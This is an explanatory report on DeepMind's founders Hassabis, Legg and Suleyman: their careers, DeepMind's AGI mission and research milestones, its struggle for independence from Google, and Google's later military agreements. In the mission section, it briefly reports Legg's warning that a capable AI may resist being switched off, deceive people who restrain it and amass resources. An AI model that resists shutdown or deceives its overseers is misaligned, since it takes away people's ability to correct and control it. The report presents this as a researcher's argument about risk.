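# DeepMind's three founders in 2026: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman

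## The three founders and where they stood in September 2026

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can. Google bought the company in 2014. By September 2026 Hassabis was chair of Google DeepMind, the lab that grew out of it, and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Legg was still at the lab as chief AGI scientist. Suleyman had left and was leading Microsoft's work on superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people at most cognitive tasks.

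AGI was an odd goal for a company in 2010. According to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), DeepMind was founded before machines could reliably tell a cat from a dog. Most AI researchers then built systems for a single task, such as recognising speech or filtering spam, and many of them didn't take talk of human-level machines seriously.

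### AGI, frontier models and the companies

Euronext, in a market report on Hassabis's change of post, explains AGI as a state in which computers "in essence become as smart as humans". That works as shorthand, but "smart" covers both how many tasks a system can do and how well it does them. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to write a letter or plan a journey. AGI requires a wide range of abilities, but the three founders set different standards for how well a system must perform across them, whether as well as an ordinary person or as well as the best people in each field.

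A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. They train it to predict text and other data, then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. This takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it. Google's frontier models are called Gemini. The models that Suleyman's division builds at Microsoft have the prefix MAI, for Microsoft AI.

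Alphabet is the holding company that owns Google and several smaller businesses. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Alphabet and Google. Hassabis also leads one of the smaller businesses, Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to look for new drugs.

Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, a separate AI research team at Google in California. According to the encyclopedia entry *Google DeepMind*, the original company still exists legally as DeepMind Technologies Limited and trades under the Google DeepMind name. Alphabet owns it through DeepMind Holdings Limited, its immediate parent. The entry lists a workforce of about 6,000 in 2025 and revenue of £1.33 billion in 2024.

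### The founders

Hassabis grew up in north London and reached master standard at chess at 13. He told Fortune that his interest in AI came from his childhood fascination with chess, astronomy and cosmology, and described AI as a way to understand the mind and the universe. As a teenager he co-designed *Theme Park*, a video game in which simulated visitors react to how the player runs an amusement park. He studied computer science at Cambridge and then ran his own games studio, Elixir, until it closed in 2005.

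He then moved into neuroscience, earning a doctorate at University College London under Eleanor Maguire, who studied memory. In a study published in 2007, he, Maguire and two colleagues asked five people with amnesia to imagine and describe new scenes, such as a day on a beach. All five had damage to the hippocampus, which people need to form memories. Most could produce only disconnected fragments, while healthy volunteers described a coherent place. The finding suggested that remembering the past and imagining something new depend on some of the same brain processes. The group was small, and one patient did about as well as the volunteers, but other researchers took the idea seriously. It was also relevant to Hassabis's interest in artificial intelligence, because a machine that plans has to represent situations it has never encountered. He became chief executive of DeepMind.

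Legg came to the subject from mathematics. He is a New Zealander who, after his first degrees, worked for an AI start-up in New York under the researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel later credited him with suggesting the phrase "artificial general intelligence" as a book title, although the physicist Mark Gubrud had already used it in print in 1997. Legg then took a doctorate in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, a theorist who studies what a perfectly rational agent would do with unlimited computing power. They proposed a formal measure of intelligence, which is roughly how well an agent achieves goals across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Nobody can compute the score exactly, but the measure was attractive because it defined intelligence without using humans as the standard. Legg finished his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*,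 in 2008, and in it he also discussed the dangers that superintelligent machines might bring. He started at DeepMind as chief scientist.

Hassabis and Legg met at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, a research centre at University College London where both held research posts after their doctorates. The unit brings together people who study the mathematics of learning in brains and people who study machine learning. It suited both men because Hassabis wanted to take ideas for AI from the brain, and Legg had a precise theory of general intelligence that was far too demanding for any real computer to run.

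Suleyman was neither a neuroscientist nor a programmer. He was some years younger than Hassabis, also grew up in north London, and knew him through Hassabis's younger brother, who was a friend. He dropped out of a philosophy and theology degree at Oxford to help set up a telephone counselling service for young Muslims. He later worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London, Ken Livingstone, and co-founded a consultancy that helped opposing groups negotiate over social problems. Hassabis suggested the idea for the company to him over a game of poker.

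At DeepMind, Suleyman first looked after products and then ran the "applied" division. Fortune (2019) reported that the division sought practical uses for the lab's research in health, energy and other fields. It also described Suleyman as one of the company's main public faces, who spoke to officials about the promise of AI and the ethical limits it needed.

### From 2010 to September 2026

Sources give different months for DeepMind's founding because some use the date of its incorporation and others the date of its launch. *Google DeepMind* gives 23 September 2010 for the incorporation and 15 November 2010 for the official launch. Longterm Wiki gives the same dates, attributing the first to Companies House, the British company register, and the second to *The Economist*.

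- **September and November 2010.** The founders incorporate DeepMind and then launch it.
- **January 2014.** Google buys the company.
- **October 2015.** Google reorganises itself under a new parent company, Alphabet.
- **March 2016.** AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in Seoul.
- **August 2019.** Suleyman goes on leave from DeepMind. A spokeswoman tells Fortune that he is "taking time out". At the end of the year he moves to a policy and product job at Google.
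- **November 2020.** AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, comes far ahead of its rivals in the field's regular blind test.
- **November 2021.** Alphabet announces Isomorphic Labs, with Hassabis at its head.
- **January 2022.** Suleyman leaves Google after seven years to become a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm, as Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* reported. Within months he co-founds Inflection AI, a chatbot company, with the investor Reid Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan.
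- **April 2023.** Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain. Hassabis becomes chief executive of the combined lab and Legg its chief AGI scientist.
- **March 2024.** Microsoft hires Suleyman to run a new division, Microsoft AI.
- **October 2024.** Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper share the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with the American biochemist David Baker. The prize to Hassabis and Jumper is for AlphaFold.
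- **November 2025.** Suleyman announces a superintelligence team inside Microsoft AI.
- **5 August 2026.** Hassabis gives up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind.
- **16 September 2026.** Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays and debate on AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, lists safety and ways to give everyone a stake in AI-driven growth among its subjects.

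The three founders worked in the same company for almost nine years. Suleyman then left the lab but stayed at Google for two more years, and he became a direct competitor only in 2022, with Inflection.

### Their posts in September 2026

| | Title | Employer | Superior | What he directs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chair of Google DeepMind; chief scientist of Alphabet; head of Isomorphic Labs | Alphabet | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Alphabet and Google | Isomorphic Labs. At Google DeepMind he advises |
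| Shane Legg | Chief AGI scientist and co-founder | Google DeepMind | No published reporting line; Koray Kavukcuoglu heads the lab | The AGI Safety Council, an internal group that analyses risks from AGI |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive of Microsoft AI | Microsoft | Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft | Microsoft's superintelligence work and its MAI models |

Hassabis's titles suggest more direct authority than he has. A company's chair normally presides over its board of directors, but *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of memos to staff from Pichai and Hassabis, describes a different job. Hassabis hands over his "day-to-day operational responsibilities", works with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters", and advises the people who run the lab.

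Those people report to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has been a researcher at DeepMind for 13 years and was previously its chief technology officer. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers, and he reports to Pichai. His title is senior vice president. Fortune (2026) notes that he does not hold Hassabis's former title of chief executive.

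The memos state whom Kavukcuoglu reports to, but not whom Hassabis reports to. The table lists Pichai as Hassabis's superior because Pichai runs Alphabet, where Hassabis is chief scientist. The duties of chief scientist are less clear, since Euronext notes that Alphabet had only just created the title and there is no predecessor whose work would show what the job involves.

Hassabis kept full executive charge of Isomorphic Labs, which Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) calls Alphabet's "AI drug discovery spinoff", and told staff that he would give it more of his time. It was the only organisation he still ran day to day in September 2026. His influence over Gemini depended on whether Pichai and Kavukcuoglu took his advice. He may have had a good deal of influence, since he and Kavukcuoglu had worked together for more than 13 years, but he did not have the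 authority to decide what the lab trained or when it released it.

Legg's position changed least. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned him in the August memos, and he kept the senior scientist's title he had held since the 2023 merger. The council he leads studies what could go wrong with AGI and how the lab should prepare, while the large engineering teams that build Gemini are on Kavukcuoglu's side of the organisation. He is also the only one of the three whose main job since 2010 has been scientific work on AGI at the lab.

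Suleyman, the founder without scientific training, is therefore the only one of the three who directly runs a division that trains large general-purpose models. He works for one of Google's biggest competitors, and he too reports to the chief executive of a very large public company.

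## The founding mission: solve intelligence, then use it for everything else

DeepMind's founding mission was "to solve intelligence and then to use that to solve everything else", according to the company profile *Google DeepMind*. Solving intelligence here means understanding it well enough to build it. Hassabis described the work to the *Guardian* as "potentially a meta-solution to any problem", meaning a tool that could produce solutions in any field.

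Behind the slogan was an argument with five premises:

- Intelligence is one general ability, so a single system could learn any task that a person can.
- Researchers can build such a system by combining findings about the brain with machine learning, in which programs improve through data or experience.
- Building it first is a quicker way to cure diseases or find new energy sources than working on each problem separately.
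- A machine of this kind could be very dangerous.
- Careful people should therefore build it before anyone else does.

Hassabis supplied the science. His research on memory and imagination had persuaded him that an intelligent system needs an internal model of the world in which it can try out possible futures. A summary of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*, on the blog tianpan.co compares the AGI Hassabis wanted to a particle accelerator, an instrument for finding out what reality is like.

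Legg's formal measure of intelligence gave some mathematical content to the claim that intelligence is one thing. He also warned that, even without being hostile, a capable machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. For the same reason, it may deceive people who try to restrain it and collect far more resources than its task requires.

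Suleyman contributed the social purpose. He cared about health, fairness and how institutions govern technology, and he wanted the lab's work put to use quickly. His later projects with British hospitals came out of this part of the mission.

The premises were in some tension from the beginning. If AGI is dangerous, a lab has reason to develop it slowly, but a lab that intends to build it first has to move faster than everyone else.

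### Why most researchers doubted the plan

AI researchers had reasons to be sceptical of AGI in 2010. The field had been through two "winters", periods when funders withdrew after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. Researchers had built successful single-task programs but still didn't know how to build a machine that could hold a conversation. They also had no agreed definition of intelligence, so they couldn't say how far away AGI was. Neural networks, the technique behind today's systems, were decades old but had too little data and computing power to do much.

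Legg used to bring up AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted. He told TIME for a 2023 profile that many people found the subject "completely bonkers". He put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50 per cent, a forecast that the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought was crazy until 2023. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Hassabis as saying at a London event, "We planned for success even back in 2010, which seems crazy ..."

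The doubters were wrong about how soon neural networks would improve. In 2012 Hinton and two graduate students trained one to recognise everyday objects in photographs with an accuracy that surprised other scientists. DeepMind was already two years old, and its founders had raised their first money without any such result to show investors.

### The investors and the choice of London

That money came from Peter Thiel, an American technology investor. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), traces the introduction to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher known for his warnings about AI. DeepMind found its first large backer partly through people who feared the technology. Hassabis spent a year preparing for the meeting. He knew Thiel loved chess, so he opened by discussing the balance between the bishop and the knight, two pieces of equal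 value but very different strengths. Thiel invited him back the next day to talk about the company.

Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time). At a Council on Foreign Relations book launch, Mallaby said Thiel got half the company. He called the sum derisory for such a stake, but said Hassabis had nobody else to ask because any product was clearly more than a decade away.

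Hassabis pitched investors on the importance of DeepMind's work instead of a business plan. When Thiel's partners asked about a product, he would answer, in Mallaby's paraphrase, that this was the biggest invention in human history and the question missed the point. He also compared DeepMind to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and liked to mention that the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction at a pedestrian crossing just outside DeepMind's first office.

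Later investors put in more. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the biography, reports a $5 million investment from Elon Musk and a $25 million round in 2013, more than half of it from Solina Chau, who was investing for the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing. Thiel had lost interest by then. According to *Book review*, a discussion of the biography on the forum LessWrong, he had backed DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else would, and by late 2012 he thought AI was too expensive and too mainstream.

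Thiel also needed persuading about London. In a 2017 talk quoted in Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), Hassabis recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and doubted that anyone could build a big technology company far from Silicon Valley. According to another review of the biography, *Book Review*, Thiel compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia.

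Hassabis chose London mainly for recruitment. American companies were overlooking good scientists in Britain and the rest of Europe, and he expected DeepMind to have "the field to ourselves for about four or five years". He also wanted to show that Britain could do it, and he argues that people from "20 square miles of the U.S." shouldn't be the only ones building a technology that will affect everyone. The recruitment argument held up well, and Google DeepMind now has thousands of researchers in the city. He had less success in spreading control more widely, because Google, which bought DeepMind, was based in those 20 square miles.

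### Atari, Go and proteins

DeepMind set out to show that one learning method could master many tasks, and it started with video games. Its first well-known program was the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. The program received only the picture on the screen and the score. It learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, and it used a neural network to estimate how many points each possible move would eventually bring. After each move it adjusted that estimate, Q(s, a), towards a target:

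r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the current screen, a is the move, and r is the points just gained. The second term is the value of the best move available on the next screen, s′. γ is slightly less than 1, so that distant points count for less than immediate ones. DQN also stored its past experience and learned from random samples of it, similar to how the hippocampus replays memories. This was the clearest example of the combination of neuroscience and machine learning that Hassabis had hoped for.

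In 2011 Legg said that AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from what it saw and carry its understanding from one to another. DQN met much of the first condition. DeepMind reported in 2015 that DQN had learned 49 games with the same design and settings, and in 29 of them it reached more than three quarters of a professional tester's score. It got practically nowhere in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must complete a long sequence of moves before scoring at all. DQN did not meet the second condition, because the researchers had to train a fresh network for each game, and skill at *Breakout* was no help with *Pong*.

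AlphaGo played Go, a harder game with 361 possible opening moves and far too many continuations for any computer to check. It used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it searched ahead only along the lines that looked worthwhile. It learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. More than 200 million people watched it beat Lee Sedol, according to the Academy of Achievement. Most researchers had expected such a win to take another ten years.

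The match was good evidence that a machine could develop something like a strong player's intuition, but weaker evidence about general intelligence. Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and every game ends with a clear winner, so a program can practise millions of times and learn the result each time. A hospital or a company doesn't offer those conditions. Huxiu compares AlphaGo to an elaborate toy that its makers put away once it had beaten the best human players.

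With AlphaFold 2, DeepMind moved from games to a problem that scientists already wanted to solve. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape in the laboratory could take years. In the 2020 blind test, AlphaFold 2 scored 92.4 out of 100, up from about 60 for the first version two years earlier. Its predictions were roughly as accurate as X-ray measurements.

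Hassabis then worked out on his phone, during a meeting, that the lab could predict the shapes of all of the roughly 200 million known proteins within a year and give the results away. He said in the interview *The hardest problem AI ever solved* (Abram) that more than 3 million scientists now use AlphaFold.

AlphaFold 2 is the best single piece of evidence that DeepMind's methods could help with "everything else", but it doesn't show that solving intelligence first is the quicker way. The program is a very good tool for one job, predicting protein structures, and people supplied the general intelligence. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades, and a team of specialists needed about four years to build it. The team's first leader thought the necessary accuracy was impossible. Hassabis replaced him after listening to the scientists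 argue and noticing that they still had plenty of ideas to try.

Once a protein's shape is known, chemists developing a drug still have to find a compound that attaches to the right part of the protein without affecting the body's other proteins. Hassabis told Abram that an average drug takes ten years to develop and that about one in ten gets through clinical trials. Some drugs developed with AlphaFold's help had reached trials by then, and Isomorphic Labs exists to speed up the remaining steps.

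Hassabis has described a plan that depends less on finishing AGI first. In his ideal world, he told Abram, scientists would have built many specialist systems like AlphaFold while an international collaboration worked carefully towards AGI. His model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many countries fund. He thought AGI might take one or two decades longer this way, but that people would have had the medical benefits in the meantime.

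### How language models changed the route

DeepMind first pursued generality by taking a learning method that worked in one setting and applying it to harder and harder ones. Large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, offered another way. Developers train such a model once, and it can then translate, summarise, answer questions and write computer code without separate training for each, mostly because the text it learned from covers almost every subject.

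According to Huxiu, Hassabis doubted that language could lead to AGI because it wasn't "grounded". A model trained only on text has descriptions of a glass of water but no experience of picking one up or spilling it. He expected more from agents that act in an environment and learn from the consequences. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first chief scientist, thought that text was a compressed description of the world, and that to predict the next word very well, a model had to learn a lot about the things the words describe.

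In 2017 researchers at Google itself published the transformer, the neural network design that made these models practical. It relates each word in a passage to the others. Sutskever quickly moved OpenAI's research over to it. DeepMind used the design in AlphaFold 2, so its scientists knew how powerful it was, but they were slower to see what it could do with text. A former OpenAI researcher who joined DeepMind in 2019 tried to alert Hassabis without giving away OpenAI's secrets, and forwarded him *Language Is Enough*, an article the researcher had already published.

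DeepMind began a language model project in 2020, aiming for 64 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. OpenAI soon released GPT-3, which had 175 billion. DeepMind responded with a model of 280 billion parameters, which it described in a paper at the end of 2021 but didn't offer to the public. *Book review* blames the delay on a preference for clever science over engineering. It argues that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters.

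This history supports the first premise more than the second. A single model that picks up many abilities from one course of training is close to what the founders predicted in 2010. But the decisive steps owed little to neuroscience and came from outside DeepMind. Hassabis was still partly right about agents. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, with people rating the answers, to turn GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT, and later used reinforcement learning to train models that work through a problem in steps. Mallaby argues that combining the two kinds of learning had been DeepMind's particular strength since 2012.

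### Did DeepMind start the race it feared?

DeepMind had helped to create its rival OpenAI. Musk hadn't given much thought to AI until Hassabis visited his rocket company, SpaceX, in about 2012. Musk explained that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow the colonists there. Musk invested in DeepMind soon afterwards, tried to buy it, and lost it to Google. In August 2015 he hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board, and by the end of the year he and Sam Altman had founded OpenAI. Metz and colleagues attribute Musk's decision to found it to his anger at losing DeepMind and his belief that Google's co-founder Larry Page was too relaxed about the danger of AI.

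The objection is that a lab can't warn powerful people about AGI without also telling them how much power it might bring. Also, if careful people should build AGI first, anyone who considers DeepMind or Google careless has a reason to start another lab. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google. In 2021, a group of researchers who thought OpenAI had become too commercial left it and founded Anthropic. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that every early AI lab began with people saying they mustn't destroy humanity.

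Suleyman answered the charge by telling Metz and colleagues, "I don't see this as a contradictory position." He thinks the benefits of AI are too large to give up and the sensible aim is to reduce the harm. In 2011, Legg made the more technical argument that nobody can make a system safe without some concrete idea of how it works, so purely abstract safety research would not get very far.

Hassabis thought there should only ever have been one team. He pictured the best scientists working together at a secluded research centre until they had built a safe superintelligence. This plan had a chance only while DeepMind was far ahead and no one with enough money wanted to compete, and neither condition lasted. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 removed much of the industry's remaining caution about releasing new models.

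Large companies would have competed over AI even without DeepMind. In 2012, before OpenAI existed, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu bid against one another for the services of Hinton and his two students until the price reached $44 million. Hinton's results in image recognition had attracted them. DeepMind's more specific contribution to the race was to make AGI a respectable goal for a company and to bring Musk into the field.

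The founders' defence is also stronger now than it was at the beginning. "We're only one actor in this now," Hassabis said in April 2026, counting five or six other leaders as well as the Chinese labs. If he resigned in protest, the others would carry on, so Mallaby thinks that staying involved may be a legitimate choice. But in 2010 there were hardly any rivals, and Hassabis expected four or five years without serious competition, so he can't have founded DeepMind because a less careful lab was about to get there first. He and Legg were betting that such a lab would appear eventually and that an early start would give them time to work on safety. Legg also saw a risk in this, and warned in 2011 that once mainstream researchers began to worry about AGI, companies or governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

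## Independence: the attempt to keep AGI out of one company's control

DeepMind's founders thought that careful people should build AGI before anyone else did. For that to work, the careful people had to be the ones making the decisions, and from 2014 Google owned the company. The founders spent the next seven years trying to keep some decisions out of Google's hands. Four separate powers were at stake:

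- choosing what the lab researches
- controlling its money and its computing power, meaning the chips and data centres that train its models
- deciding when to release a system, who may use it and for what
- deciding who owns and directs a finished AGI

A lab can have one of these powers without the others. University scientists, for example, often choose their own research while somebody else pays for it. DeepMind was in much the same position for its first nine years at Google. It depended on Google for money, and its founders tried to use contracts, and later a new legal structure, to control how its technology was used and who owned AGI.

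### The sale in January 2014

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google, but he had an alternative to selling. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, reports that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched out a business in which it would design games to pay for its research. A Reuters investigation, republished by bdnews24 (2025), emphasises the need for money more. Several people familiar with the decision said that Hassabis and his partners feared losing their independence but reasoned that a sale would help DeepMind survive and give them time for science. Both accounts could be right, since income from games might have supported a small lab but could hardly have paid for data centres like Google's.

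Google has never disclosed what it paid, so the published prices come from unnamed sources. Three of them told Reuters the total was around $650 million, and Euronext uses the same figure. Hodson gives $600 million. British newspapers often give £400 million, which was about $660 million at the exchange rate then. A 2014 regulatory filing shows that Hassabis owned 21 per cent of DeepMind, so his share was worth roughly $125 million to $140 million.

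The founders also asked for conditions. DeepMind would stay in London and operate as a separate entity. Google would set up an ethics board to oversee the lab's technology and would not allow anyone to use that technology for military purposes.

### The ethics board and the Review Agreement

The promise of an ethics board got a lot of publicity, but its members' names never became public. Elon Musk hosted the board's first meeting and was backing a competitor within a few months.

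The board rested on a contract that outsiders did not know about until Hodson described it in 2019. A person familiar with the sale told him that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior London barristers, in the year before the sale. The agreement stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. It also put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the lab might create it, under the Ethics Board. Another source said that all three founders sat on this board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement but said that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

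Hodson's source thought the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. This is hard to judge because neither company has published the text, but there are two obvious difficulties. The agreement applied to AGI, so somebody had to decide when a system qualified, and even the three founders define AGI differently. Google was also DeepMind's only shareholder, and under British company law a sole shareholder can normally vote out a subsidiary's directors. Google could therefore dismiss the people who would have to enforce the contract against it. The barristers may have found a way round this, for instance by giving the panel's members legal rights of their own.

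The agreement was no help with products that fell short of AGI. Suleyman had set up a health division at DeepMind and had written in 2016 that it would never link patient data with Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and news came five days later that it would absorb DeepMind's. DeepMind's partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind told Hodson that everyone had agreed to the change and that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, but Hodson took the episode as a sign that Google could take over the outlying parts of DeepMind when it wanted to. He also wrote that Google had interfered little with the lab until then.

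### Project Mario, 2015 to 2021

Even with a contract, DeepMind was still part of Google, and by 2015 Hassabis wanted to get it out. Sebastian Mallaby calls this effort Project Mario. His account draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*.

When Google reorganised itself under Alphabet in 2015, some of its ventures, including the self-driving car unit now known as Waymo, were due to become separate companies alongside Google. Hassabis wanted the same status for DeepMind. This first proposal was modest, because Alphabet would still have owned the lab, though Google would no longer have been in charge of it.

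Alphabet's executives, including chief financial officer Ruth Porat, refused. According to bdnews24, they told Hassabis that AI was too strategic to spin off, and that Waymo could expect a wide range of customers while DeepMind had only Google.

Hassabis responded by looking for more ways for DeepMind to distinguish itself, which he hoped would strengthen his case. He told staff to choose problems so big that solving one could win a Nobel Prize. But impressive results also made DeepMind more valuable to Google. AI was already too strategic for Google to let go in 2015, and it became more so after AlphaGo's victory the following March.

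In 2017 Hassabis and other leaders of the lab told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to break away from Google. By then the founders were considering a more radical change than becoming a separate Alphabet company like Waymo. They suggested giving DeepMind the same kind of legal structure as a nonprofit, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they were trying to build.

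This would have fixed the main weakness of the Review Agreement. A nonprofit has no shareholders who can claim its profits, and its directors have to pursue its stated purpose. If DeepMind had owned its technology under such a structure, its board could have refused a request from Google without fear that Google would replace it. But DeepMind would have needed someone to pay for its research without owning the results.

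Neither side could impose its wishes on the other. Many of DeepMind's researchers felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, and Google preferred having them in a semi-independent London lab to losing them to Facebook or Apple. But Google had the money, and it had some hold over the founders through their earn-outs, the part of the sale price they could collect only after staying for an agreed time. A source close to DeepMind told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed the earn-outs by two years.

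The founders' position weakened in 2019. Suleyman left the lab, and in December Larry Page, who had long been interested in AI and sympathetic to DeepMind, stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive. Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, replaced him.

Around the same time, Hassabis turned down another way of keeping AGI out of one company's control. An OpenAI executive proposed over dinner in Silicon Valley that if either lab got close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two teams should work together. OpenAI wanted to make sure neither lab cut corners on safety. According to bdnews24, Hassabis preferred DeepMind to carry on alone, and some people who know him say he believes he is the scientist best placed to develop AI safely. This makes the motive for Project Mario less clear than the founders' argument about a single company suggests, because an independent DeepMind would have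 taken AGI away from Google without necessarily sharing control with anyone else.

The talks ended in April 2021. The next month, Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Google had rejected DeepMind's request for more independence. According to The Verge's summary of that report, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, Google thought a nonprofit structure made no sense after it had put so much money into the lab. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a board of mostly senior Google executives, would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. Olson apparently did not report what had happened to the older Ethics Board.

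DeepMind kept freedom in its daily work and a generous budget. A spokesperson described this as "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support" and said the company had explored different structures to find the best one for its mission. In the statement, the spokesperson did not mention who would control AGI, which was the founders' reason for wanting a new structure.

### What Google paid for

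Google had a strong financial case. DeepMind spent £200 million on staff alone in 2017. It lost £282 million that year and £477 million in 2019.

DeepMind's later accounts do not show that it could have supported itself, although they look healthier. It recorded more than $7.8 billion in revenue over the five years to 2024, according to bdnews24, all of it from other parts of Alphabet paying for DeepMind's technology. Because its only customer was also its owner, that revenue mostly reflects what Alphabet decided to pay. The filings also show that the lab has used more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital for operating expenses.

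Outsiders also find it hard to tell how much DeepMind's technology was worth to Google. DeepMind said in 2016 that its algorithms had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by 40 per cent. Some insiders told Hodson that such claims were overblown, since Google had used algorithms for the same purpose long before it bought DeepMind.

Hassabis accepted all this money but gave up surprisingly little control over research. The clearest example is a project to apply AI to financial trading, which DeepMind began discussing with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, in December 2015. Hassabis told the visitors that DeepMind was "an Apollo programme", and one person said that after that, talk of markets sounded "grubby". DeepMind later continued without BlackRock and put more than 20 researchers and engineers on the project. In simulations the system sometimes did better than the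 market, but Hassabis was more interested in other things, and the project faded away. A division under close commercial supervision would probably have had to explain dropping a project that might make money. If DeepMind had seriously expected to operate without Google, it might also have been keener to keep the project.

Hassabis had less freedom with money. Before AlphaGo's match in Seoul, he promised the winner a $1 million prize without Google's approval. Google paid, and the money eventually went to nonprofits, but some of Alphabet's finance staff were unhappy about having to find it in a hurry.

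### The merger with Google Brain

ChatGPT ended the arrangement under which DeepMind did research and other parts of Google made products. Google had invented the transformer, but OpenAI was the first to build a hugely popular chatbot with it. In April 2023 Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, which Jeff Dean had co-founded in 2011. *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an attempt to keep from falling behind. Dean became chief scientist of the combined lab and Hassabis its chief executive.

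Hassabis gained power from the merger, because he now directed nearly all of Google's main AI research instead of one of two competing teams. But his lab had less freedom to choose its aims. It had to quickly produce Gemini, the model on which Google's search engine, chatbot and other products would depend. In September 2025, a new image editor called Nano Banana brought 13 million first-time users to the Gemini app in four days. DeepMind had avoided this kind of product work for most of its history.

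The merger also made the old contractual protections harder to apply. Before 2023, a lawyer could at least have tried to identify DeepMind's own technology. But two research teams built Gemini using Google's chips and data, so it would be very difficult to say which part belonged to the company that had signed the Review Agreement.

After Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair in August 2026, several engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputes this, saying that London remains central and that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

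### The weapons pledge and the Pentagon

The condition on military use was the easiest of the 2014 terms to understand, and Google's own policy supported it for some years. In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. Thousands of employees signed a letter against it, and several resigned. Google's leaders resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract. Nolan (2026) writes that the protest left Google wary of any work for the American defence industry.

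Google then published AI principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. In the same year, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman signed a public pledge not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision.

In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis, who had asked in 2014 for a ban on military use, announced and defended the new version in a blog post written with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. They argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on goals that include national security.

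In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". OpenAI and Musk's company xAI already had agreements for classified use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google said it was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI companies. It described the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. *'Incredibly Ashamed'* also cites a Reuters report that such deals were worth up to $200 million for each company.

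On paper, the agreement rules out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight. But Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust the model's safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. A company normally enforces its terms by monitoring how customers use a product and cutting off those who break the rules. That is much harder on a classified network, where the customer controls what the company can see.

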